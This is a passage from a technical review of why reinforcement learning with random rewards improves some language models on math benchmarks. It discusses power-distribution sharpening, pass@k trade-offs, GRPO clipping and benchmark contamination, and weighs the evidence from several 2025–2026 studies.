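Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely outputs, but it acts on one token at a time. A temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at that step, without taking into account the probabilities of the tokens that could follow.

Suppose a solution can open with token $a$, which has probability 0.45 and allows only one continuation, or with token $b$, which has probability 0.55 and leads to two equally likely continuations. The complete texts have probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution raises the chance of opening with $a$ from 0.45 to 0.57, because $a$ leads to the most likely complete text. Sampling at a temperature of ½ instead lowers that chance from 0.45 to 0.40, because $b$ is the more likely first token.

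Tomihari and Sato derive the size of this discrepancy for any pair of tokens. The odds of $a$ against $b$ under the power distribution equal the low-temperature odds multiplied by

$$\exp\big[(\alpha - 1)\,(H_\alpha(b) - H_\alpha(a))\big]$$

Here $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, of the possible continuations after each token. It is 0 for $a$ and $\ln 2$ for $b$, so the factor is 2. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours openings with few likely continuations. Karan and Du suggest that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible early step can leave the model with no good way to finish.

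### Matching GRPO without training

Nobody can compute the power distribution for a language model directly, because the denominator is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' relative probabilities under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the model is to generate each. After ten attempts it moves to the next block. The procedure uses no correct answers and leaves the weights unchanged, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

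The next table gives some of their results at $\alpha = 4$. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GRPO here means training with correct rewards on MATH problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
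| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 87 per cent as much as GRPO did. Phi is a less useful comparison because GRPO barely improved it.

Lowering the temperature alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0 per cent, close to its score of 70.8 per cent after random-reward training. This match is weak evidence that random-reward training sharpens the model, because the Lorem ipsum prompt had much the same effect.

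Later methods are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a factor for each token that measures how concentrated the token's possible continuations are. In the example above, the factor is 1 for $a$ and ½ for $b$. The paper's method estimates these factors by sampling short continuations. It runs more than ten times as fast as repeated revision and matches or beats GRPO in several settings on MATH-500, HumanEval and GPQA.

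In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to produce sharpened answers in one attempt. During training, the model writes 16 candidate solutions in parallel, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns each one a weight according to the power distribution. The model then learns to imitate the highly weighted solutions. This raised accuracy by up to 23.0 points on MATH-500 and 27.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

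With the same starting model and number of steps, the sharpening method beat GRPO by 3.8 points on MATH-500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME. However, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.9 points. Training also used only 600 prompts, and GRPO learned nothing from any prompt whose rollouts all earned the same reward. The result shows that sharpening can compete with a short GRPO run, but not that sharpening is all GRPO does.

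### When sharpening goes too far

A model can also learn to sharpen through reinforcement learning. Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the original model, and a penalty of weight $\beta$ discourages drift from that model, the best policy is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. A penalty weight of ⅓ gives $\alpha = 4$. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the most likely answer.

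*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training on this reward, without the penalty, with training on correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3 per cent on MATH-500. Sharpening raised its score to 63.5 per cent at the best checkpoint, but the score fell to 19.6 per cent by the end of training. Training on correct answers raised the score to 66.9 per cent, and that gain lasted.

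Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse to length. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, which favours short texts. A 600-token solution with an average token probability of 0.99 has an overall probability of about 0.0024. A ten-token guess with an average of 0.7 has a probability of about 0.028, making it about 12 times as likely. Raising both probabilities to the power $\alpha = 4$ increases that ratio to about 19,000. When they calculated the reward over a fixed number of tokens, the model finished at 60.0 per cent instead of collapsing.

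In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling increased the average length of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions from 600 tokens to 679. A possible explanation, from Mittal and colleagues, is that methods that sharpen during sampling have too little computation to find the most likely texts, so they stop while sharpening still helps. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues correct the bias towards short answers directly, by adjusting the weights so that a candidate gains nothing from ending early.

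Sharpening also did worse on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Power sampling scored below ordinary sampling, and training on correct answers scored highest. The worked examples suggest this is because the answer a model is most likely to give is more often wrong when the problem is hard.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines how training problems affect one another when a model is rewarded for giving its own majority answer. This reward helps when the initial majority is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the paper's theory, adding training problems slows the sharpening on each one but does not slow a shift shared by all of them. With enough problems, the shared shift can dominate and cause the model to collapse. Generalisation between problems can prevent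 this, so more data does not always make collapse more likely.

### One attempt against many

If training only sharpens a model, it should make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without enabling it to produce new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

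Sharpening can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. The correct answer has probability 0.4 in the first example. In a second problem, it might have probability 0.05, with a single wrong answer at 0.95. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising raises the correct answer's probability to 0.73 in the first problem and cuts it to about 0.003 in the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 22.5 to 36.5 per cent, but pass@64 falls from 98 to 58 per cent.

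Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. According to Tomihari and Sato's summary, models trained with RLVR often did better than their base models at small $k$ and worse at large $k$. Karan and Du found something similar on MATH-500, where GRPO's pass@k levelled off as $k$ grew. Power sampling beat GRPO at every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model at the largest $k$ they tried, so a method can raise single-attempt accuracy without reducing variety.

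More recent results vary by model and benchmark. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, a different team from the one that studied clipping and entropy, measured pass@64 before and after GRPO with correct rewards:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before (%) | After (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 34.7 | 39.9 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
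| AMC 2023 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.7 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 44.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.1 | 92.8 | 89.5 | 77.3 |

The Llama model's results fit Yue and colleagues' account. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on three benchmarks but better on the two hardest. Simple sharpening would not be expected to produce those gains if the model's favourite answers on the two hardest benchmarks were mostly wrong. Mittal and colleagues also found that training on correct answers improved Qwen3-4B's pass@k. Tomihari and Sato cite a study by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*) in which models given prolonged reinforcement learning beat base models over a wide range of $k$. Falling pass@k is therefore common after GRPO but not inevitable, and the length of training may matter.

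None of these tests used random rewards. Mao and colleagues leave pass@k under random rewards to future work, and say their models may simply have learned to choose better among outputs. Before random-reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solves 94.1 per cent of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, far above its single-attempt score after that training. The whole gain could in principle come from the model giving correct answers more often on problems it could already solve.

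### Why correct rewards make GRPO sharpen

Park, Hwang and colleagues attribute the concentration to two features of the GRPO update. One is that a solution is reinforced once for each time it is sampled. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05. A group of eight rollouts will contain, on average, four copies of the first and 0.4 of the second. Every copy gets the same advantage, so the first solution receives ten times as much total reinforcement.

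The other is the importance ratio, $\rho$, which scales each token's unclipped contribution to the gradient because $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho = \rho A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If earlier updates on the batch have raised a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, its ratio is 1.1 and its next contribution is 10 per cent larger than it would be without the ratio. Park, Hwang and colleagues argue that this feedback makes already favoured choices increasingly dominant.

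The remedy gives less weight to likely solutions and to tokens whose probability is close to 1. Compared with GRPO, it raised average pass@64 by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 3.6 for the 7B model and 11.3 for the Llama model. These gains support the diagnosis only loosely. Exact copies of a long solution almost never occur, so the method uses the average probability per token as a proxy for expected repetition. Solutions averaging 0.9 and 0.8 per token therefore differ in weight by only 12.5 per cent, although at 600 tokens the first is vastly more likely.

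*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports the same preference for likely solutions in a two-layer network with no language pretraining. GRPO lowered pass@32 on the harder versions of the task, and adding a reward for unlikely solutions reversed the decline.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, places the cause in the objective itself. Let $q(a)$ be the model's probability of final answer $a$, summed over all the texts that reach it, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes, is $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$. Rearranging it gives

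$$\text{pass@1} = q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The last term, the sharpening part, is half the chance that two samples agree. It grows when probability concentrates on any answer, right or wrong. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the Brier part is 0.11 and the sharpening part is 0.19. The sharpening part rewards each answer in proportion to its probability, so the common wrong answer gets a larger reward than the correct one.

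On a single problem this does no harm, because the Brier part outweighs it and the combined gradient still raises the probability of the correct answer. The conflict arises when a model can't tell problems apart. Suppose the answer is A for 70 per cent of them and B for the rest. Always answering A gives a pass@1 of 70 per cent, while answering A and B in their true proportions gives 58 per cent, so training on pass@1 favours always answering A. But with 16 attempts at each problem, answering in proportion would solve more than 99 per cent of them, while always answering A would still solve 70 per cent.

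Fan also measured which errors GRPO removes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on correct rewards for 150 steps and then answered each MATH-500 problem 16 times:

| Source of error | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature to 0.6 removes it | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| A majority vote over 16 answers removes it | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| The correct answer appears but loses the vote | 15.6 | 16.8 |
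| The correct answer never appears | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| All errors | 61.2 | 48.6 |

All of the improvement came from removing errors that a user could have removed without training the model or knowing the correct answers. A lower temperature would have removed the errors behind two-thirds of it. This is good evidence of sharpening in that run. The evidence that training hurt minority answers is weaker, because a rise of 1.2 points amounts to about six problems.

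### Replacing the checker with a coin

These accounts explain how GRPO makes a model concentrate on likely answers when rewards depend on correctness. With random rewards, an answer's advantage doesn't depend on its content, so most of these mechanisms no longer consistently push the model towards likely answers.

Repetition no longer favours the common solution, because the advantages of its four copies have an expected total of zero. More copies can make the random change in its probability larger, but the change can be in either direction. An importance ratio of 1.1 makes both upward and downward pushes 10 per cent larger, so they still cancel on average unless training reuses rollouts whose rewards have already affected the ratio.

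The pass@1 explanation fails for a simpler reason: the objective is no longer pass@1. If a coin flip rewards each answer with probability $\gamma$, the expected reward is $\gamma$ whatever the model says, so its gradient is zero. Fan's algebra would still allow a sharpening term of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$, but the gradient of the remainder, $\gamma - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$, would exactly cancel the gradient of that term.

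*Rate or Fate?* describes another form of sharpening, in which a model starts with several correct ways of reasoning and the most likely one eventually crowds out the others. This also depends on an informative checker. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, five runs with chance-level rewards averaged 13.4 per cent, compared with 12.8 before training. Clipping was on in these runs but did not produce a noticeable gain for this model and task.

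Sampling noise remains, and *Rate or Fate?* compares it to genetic drift, the random change in how common each gene variant is in a finite population. Under pure drift, one variant eventually replaces the others, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its initial share. If answers behaved the same way, the correct answer in the first example would win in 40 per cent of runs and a wrong one in the other 60 per cent. Each run would end with a highly concentrated model, but average accuracy would stay at 40 per cent. The power distribution raises it to 73 per cent. The analogy is imperfect because training changes a model's probabilities only indirectly, through its scores, and because unclipped noise can spread probability out, as it did in some of Chen and colleagues' simulations.

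That leaves clipping, which can favour likely outputs even under random rewards, though its importance is in dispute. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers on both sides agree that a model's existing tendencies, or prior, can override the prediction of neutral drift if they are strong. But those tendencies only determine what a push towards likely answers would achieve, and something else has to supply the push.

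Mao and colleagues prove that swapping the correct answers for any others would leave the distribution of random-reward training runs unchanged. Random-reward training therefore cannot sharpen the model only on questions where its most likely answer is right. If it sharpens Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it should make the model's common wrong answers more likely as well as its common right ones, and pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ stays level or falls.

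Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measure sharpening more directly by plotting the log-probabilities of a trained model's tokens against those of the original model and fitting a line. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and their training produced slopes between 1.19 and 2.02. Applying this method to random-reward runs with and without clipping would show whether the model sharpens in either case, and whether the runs that sharpen most are the ones that improve.

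## Are the gains recalled answers rather than better reasoning?

Making a model's most likely answers even more likely raises its score if those answers tend to be right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may assign a high probability to a correct answer because it can solve the problem, or because its pretraining data included the problem and its answer. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in training data.

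*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that random rewards appear to work on Qwen mainly because of contamination. The paper also considers an alternative explanation, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit even from noisy updates. If so, random rewards should also improve Qwen's performance on problems it can't have seen.

### Finishing half a question

The team first tested whether models could complete benchmark questions cut off after 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their text. The models always took the most likely next token. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question word for word, then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

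The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining text exactly from the first 60 per cent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

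The LiveMathBench version dates from May 2025, so it is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, as is AIME 2025. Alibaba's later Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced 43.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions.

The MATH-500 result is hard to explain unless Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many of the questions in pretraining. A low score on this kind of test is less conclusive. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that the test can miss problems a model has seen in different words.

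The team also checked whether the continuations contained the right answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2 per cent of the problems correctly when given the full text, 53.6 per cent when given the first 60 per cent of it and 41.2 per cent when given the first 40 per cent. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 problems right from the full text and four from the first 40 per cent. But a model that remembers a question can write out the rest and then solve it, as Qwen2.5-7B appeared to do with 2²⁴. So these scores are better evidence that the model remembers questions than that it remembers answers.

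The answers to some incomplete questions may also be easy to guess. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered 15.0 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60 per cent of each question. This model is a fairer comparison than the Llama base model, which answered only 1.6 per cent correctly even with the full text.

Recall also depends on the prompt. When the team added Qwen's chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent when it was given 60 per cent of the text, and from 72.2 to 50.6 per cent when it was given the full text. Like Liu and colleagues, the team concludes that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template. That adaptation could restore reasoning as well as recall, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

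### Fresh arithmetic problems

To get problems that no model could have memorised, the team wrote a program called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with $i$ operations, it takes two shorter expressions that have $i-1$ operations between them and joins them with a random choice of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The team made 1,000 problems of each length from one to twenty operations. One five-step problem is

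$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

A model rarely gets every digit of such an answer right, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be 0. The team gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\,1\right)$$

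where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 earns 0.495.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model's score rose steadily and passed the original model's best result in 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and any improvement was marginal. The team attributes the small improvements to better formatting and reports that they faded as the problems got longer. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

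The team concludes that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation for the MATH-500 gain. But besides using problems the model could not have seen, this experiment changed the training data from DeepScaleR competition problems to bare arithmetic. A long calculation offers little choice of method, so a model that had become better at choosing methods might show no gain. Random-reward runs also vary so much between seeds that a few flat curves are weak evidence.

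A better control would train on DeepScaleR as before and then test on new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* comes closer by testing a checkpoint from Shao and colleagues on LiveMathBench. Accuracy improved only slightly, and on the same questions whether the training rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes the gain to better formatting and existing skills, since the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, LiveMathBench is much harder than MATH-500. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7 per cent of it in the Fudan team's test without a template, so there were few solvable problems on which better formatting could help.

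### Similar text before and after training

The Fudan team also used ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers before and after training. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and identical texts score 1.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
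| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's next-token probabilities also changed less on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* interprets this smaller change as a sign that training made the model retrieve memorised answers, rather than just encouraging habits such as code reasoning.

A more ordinary explanation is that the arithmetic models trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, so their answers were more likely to change. Another is that written solutions share stock phrases, while one early difference in a long calculation changes most of the numbers after it. Average overlap can also be high even if the model writes more code. In the random-reward run that Shao and colleagues analysed, the model kept the same strategy on 301 of the 500 problems, so it could have changed its approach completely on the other 199.

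### Why memory still needs a push

Even if the model has memorised the answers, that doesn't explain why training on random rewards should make it recall them more often.

The Fudan team uses clipping bias to fill this gap. They reuse Shao and colleagues' example of a token with probability 0.85, which can't reach its upper limit because that limit is above 1. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the team argues that it mostly stays between them and gets no push from clipping. They then looked at the probabilities of numbers in the model's answers to 100 problems from each benchmark. On MATH-500, these were consistently high before and after random-reward training. On ten-step arithmetic they were more spread out, with 0.5 a typical value. Clipping should therefore strengthen the MATH-500 answers and have little effect on the arithmetic answers.

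The reasoning about the two tokens needs correcting. A token at 0.5 reaches its upper limit after its log-odds shift by 0.41, while a token at 0.85 reaches its lower limit only after a shift of −0.98. The 0.5 token therefore leaves its range more easily, although the pushes still balance if it has only one alternative and the two are equally likely. The conclusion can still hold, but only if clipping is strong enough to matter, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

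The measured probabilities are also weak evidence of memorization, because the team took them from complete answers, in which the earlier steps often determine the next number. After "36 + 81 =", a competent model will give 117 a high probability whether or not it has seen the problem before.

If the model already strongly favoured the right answers, it is also unclear why it so often failed to give them before training. The team suggests that the model was unlikely to use the answer format, and that recall improved once it had learned the format. But they also argue that clipping favours what is already likely, so it would not be expected to teach a rare format. The format may not have been so rare, since the grader could read about four-fifths of the model's answers with the default prompt. Clipping could then have favoured the format too, but formatting alone is unlikely to explain the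 whole gain.

Random drift could also increase recall. The chat template suppresses recall, so a model that happened to become less sensitive to the template might recall more answers even if clipping had no effect. Repeating the partial-question test with the template at several points in a random-reward run would show whether recall increases along with the score.

### Looking for recall inside the model

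*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for signs of memorised answers inside the network. One of its measures is perplexity, which is 1 if a model is certain of every token in a text and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers conclude that Qwen was learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. However, training on incorrect labels consistently rewards particular answers, so this result may not apply to random rewards.

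The researchers then tried to locate the shortcut within the model. Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward block, which earlier research has linked to stored facts. They restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on MATH-500 problems that they considered leaked fell from 98 to 86 per cent, while accuracy on other problems barely changed. Restoring layers 21 and 22 had half the effect. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70 per cent in every version of the test.

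The main weakness is that the researchers counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes the conclusion, because a problem the model solved through better formatting or a better method would count as leaked too. They also selected Minerva Math because its scores changed so much and treated it as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its questions in the Fudan team's test.

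The original model also scored 78 per cent on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems in the layer experiment, even though by definition it should have got all of them wrong. Different prompts or sampling settings might explain this, but the original model could already answer most of those problems under some conditions.

In another experiment, the researchers strengthened or weakened ten neurons in layer 18, which moved accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by about four points in either direction. Their selection method favoured neurons associated with the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them partly supplies the answer. The comparison with LiveMathBench is more useful, because the same procedure had no consistent effect there.

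A final test roughly estimates how much of the gain depends on the proposed shortcut. A classifier used the model's layer 19 activity to flag prompts that looked leaked, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons for those prompts only. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The model then got 19 of the 128 wrong.

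About 15 per cent of the newly solved problems therefore depended on these neurons. The share should be larger if recall explains most of the gain, though the model might also recall answers through other parts of the network. Because the intervention never ran on the newer benchmarks, their unchanged scores show that the classifier is selective, but not that the neurons are irrelevant to reasoning.

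### Changing the numbers or the wording

A month before the Fudan paper appeared, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems. A memorised answer would be wrong for the new numbers, so the model must have worked something out in those cases. But it could still have memorised the method, such as a program for converting numbers to base six, which would work on any number.

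The base-six question also showed that rewording a problem can stop the model from writing code, so Shao and colleagues suspect that it saw many code solutions in pretraining. Both teams trace the gain to pretraining, but they disagree about whether the model mainly retrieves answers or methods. The difference matters because a method can help with new problems.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for memorised methods by changing 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, each in two ways. The simple change leaves the original method valid, while the hard change makes it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.49 per cent lower on the hard versions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 per cent lower. *MATH-Perturb* warns that models may apply a practised method without checking whether it still fits.

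Testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems before and after random-reward training could help to separate three explanations of its gain:

| Source of the gain | Original problems | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answers | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Recalled methods | gain | gain | little or no gain |
| Better reasoning | gain | gain | gain |

Shao and colleagues' evidence from problems with changed numbers doesn't fill in this table, because it concerns the model before training. It shows that the model can do more than recall answers, but not that random rewards made it use those other abilities more.

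### Gains without stored answers

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba lists none of the collections in DeepScaleR among its training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the contamination explanation concerns the test problems more than the training problems. The two sets of training data may also overlap, because Alibaba's list includes NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 competition problems, and DeepScaleR draws on the AMC and AIME competitions.

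They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, gained less from random rewards than a distilled Llama model. This suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a large gain, although the 1.5B model may have memorised less because it is smaller. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found weaker signs of leakage in the 1.5B model than in the 7B model.

The Llama result would be stronger evidence if the model were uncontaminated, but Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it is. They write in the main text that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they call the Llama family uncontaminated. If the main text is right, the model's improvement on MATH-500 could also involve recall.

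Wu and colleagues suggest in *Mirage or Method?* that surprising reinforcement learning results depend on how good a model already is at the task. They measure this with pass@k, which counts a correct answer as a success whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. A high pass@k on MATH-500 therefore can't show whether a model is good at math or has seen the test.

The best evidence that models can improve without recalling stored answers comes from Mao and colleagues, who found large gains for OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. With random rewards, later checkpoints also tended to gain more on questions about invented facts, whose answers could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

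Mao and colleagues then replaced the training problems with random tokens. They took another OLMo 2 checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent on held-out arithmetic problems, and trained it with random rewards. In one version, the prompt still included instructions to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. In the other version, the whole prompt was random tokens, and accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

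The training prompts contained no real problem whose answer the model could recall, so something other than recall must explain the gain in the best run. Training may have made the model more likely to write out a full solution in the requested format. Memorised methods could still have helped, because the test problems resemble familiar school exercises and OLMo 2's mid-training includes task-focused data. Mao and colleagues saw the same contrast between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards can therefore improve a model without stored answers, though stored answers could still account for part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, because the model had evidently seen many of its questions.

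## Why do some models gain from random rewards and others lose?

Random rewards can improve a model that has no stored answers to recall, but they leave many models unchanged and make some worse. Most of the base Llama and OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues trained did not benefit. Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthens what a model already tends to do, so its score rises only if those tendencies lead to right answers. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to improve, because random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most of its training problems right.

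### Stronger and weaker models

Besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models that reason at length before answering, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B. They used the same settings as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the fair-coin rewards, except for the limit on answer length.

| Model | Training problems | Answer limit (tokens) | Clipping | Runs | Result |
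|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepScaleR | 8,192 | on | 6 | gains comparable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepScaleR | 8,192 | off | 1 | rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent, then collapsed |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | past AIME | 8,192 | on | — | steady early gains |
| QwQ-32B | past AIME | 8,192 | on | — | steady early gains |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 4,096 | on | 6 | no comparable gain |

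Base Llama models tend to get worse and the distilled one improved, which fits the claim that stronger models benefit more. But Chen and colleagues' chart of average improvements uses runs without clipping for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and runs with clipping for the other two models, so the runs differ in clipping as well as model strength.

The unclipped Llama run had gained 11 points by step 100 but collapsed around step 150, so its reported result depends heavily on when training stops.

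### Measuring the damage

Chen and colleagues support their explanation with a model of "reward misalignment". Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct and $n_i$ are wrong. Subtract the group's average reward $\bar r$ from each reward, then add up the results for the correct rollouts:

$$S = \sum_{k\ \text{correct}} (r_k - \bar r)$$

A positive $S$ means that the update favours correct answers as a class. With a perfect checker, every correct rollout earns 1 and the average reward is $n_c/G$, so

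$$S_{\text{ideal}} = n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c n_i}{G}$$

A coin makes two kinds of error. It rewards some wrong answers, which are false positives, and leaves some correct answers unrewarded, which are false negatives. If there are $f$ false positives and $g$ false negatives, the group earns $n_c - g + f$ rewards in total, and the damage is

$$D = S_{\text{ideal}} - S = \frac{n_c f + n_i g}{G}$$

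A fair coin produces $n_i/2$ false positives and $n_c/2$ false negatives on average. Substituting these gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{n_c n_i}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(D) = \frac{n_c n_i}{4G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.87 to 0.66. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why stronger models train more steadily and improve more often.

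### Less damage is not a gain

The formula gives the same expected damage if the numbers of correct and wrong answers are swapped. The expected damage is therefore the same for a model that gets 4 of 16 answers right as for one that gets 12 right, and it is zero for a model that gets none right. Making a model stronger reduces the damage only once the model solves more than half of its training problems.

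A more basic problem is that the formula cannot explain why any model improves. The expected damage equals $S_{\text{ideal}}$, the entire signal that correct labels would have given, so the expected signal left is zero however strong the model is. The model that gets 14 of 16 right loses less signal only because correct labels would have given it less, and this smaller loss does not push it towards correct answers.

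The formula also ranks the models badly. The next table gives the expected damage for a group of 16, calculated from each model's MATH-500 score before training. The Qwen and OLMo scores come from Shao and colleagues' evaluations.

| Model | Score before training (%) | Expected damage | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 1.3 | roughly none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 3.7 | small |
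| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 4.0 | often a large gain |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.6 | 3.6 | a gain |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the highest expected damage and often gains a lot, while OLMo2-7B has the lowest and gains nothing. This test is rough because the damage depends on accuracy on the training problems, which may differ from accuracy on MATH-500. But if the training problems are harder, more of the models fall below 50% accuracy, where the formula predicts less damage for weaker models.

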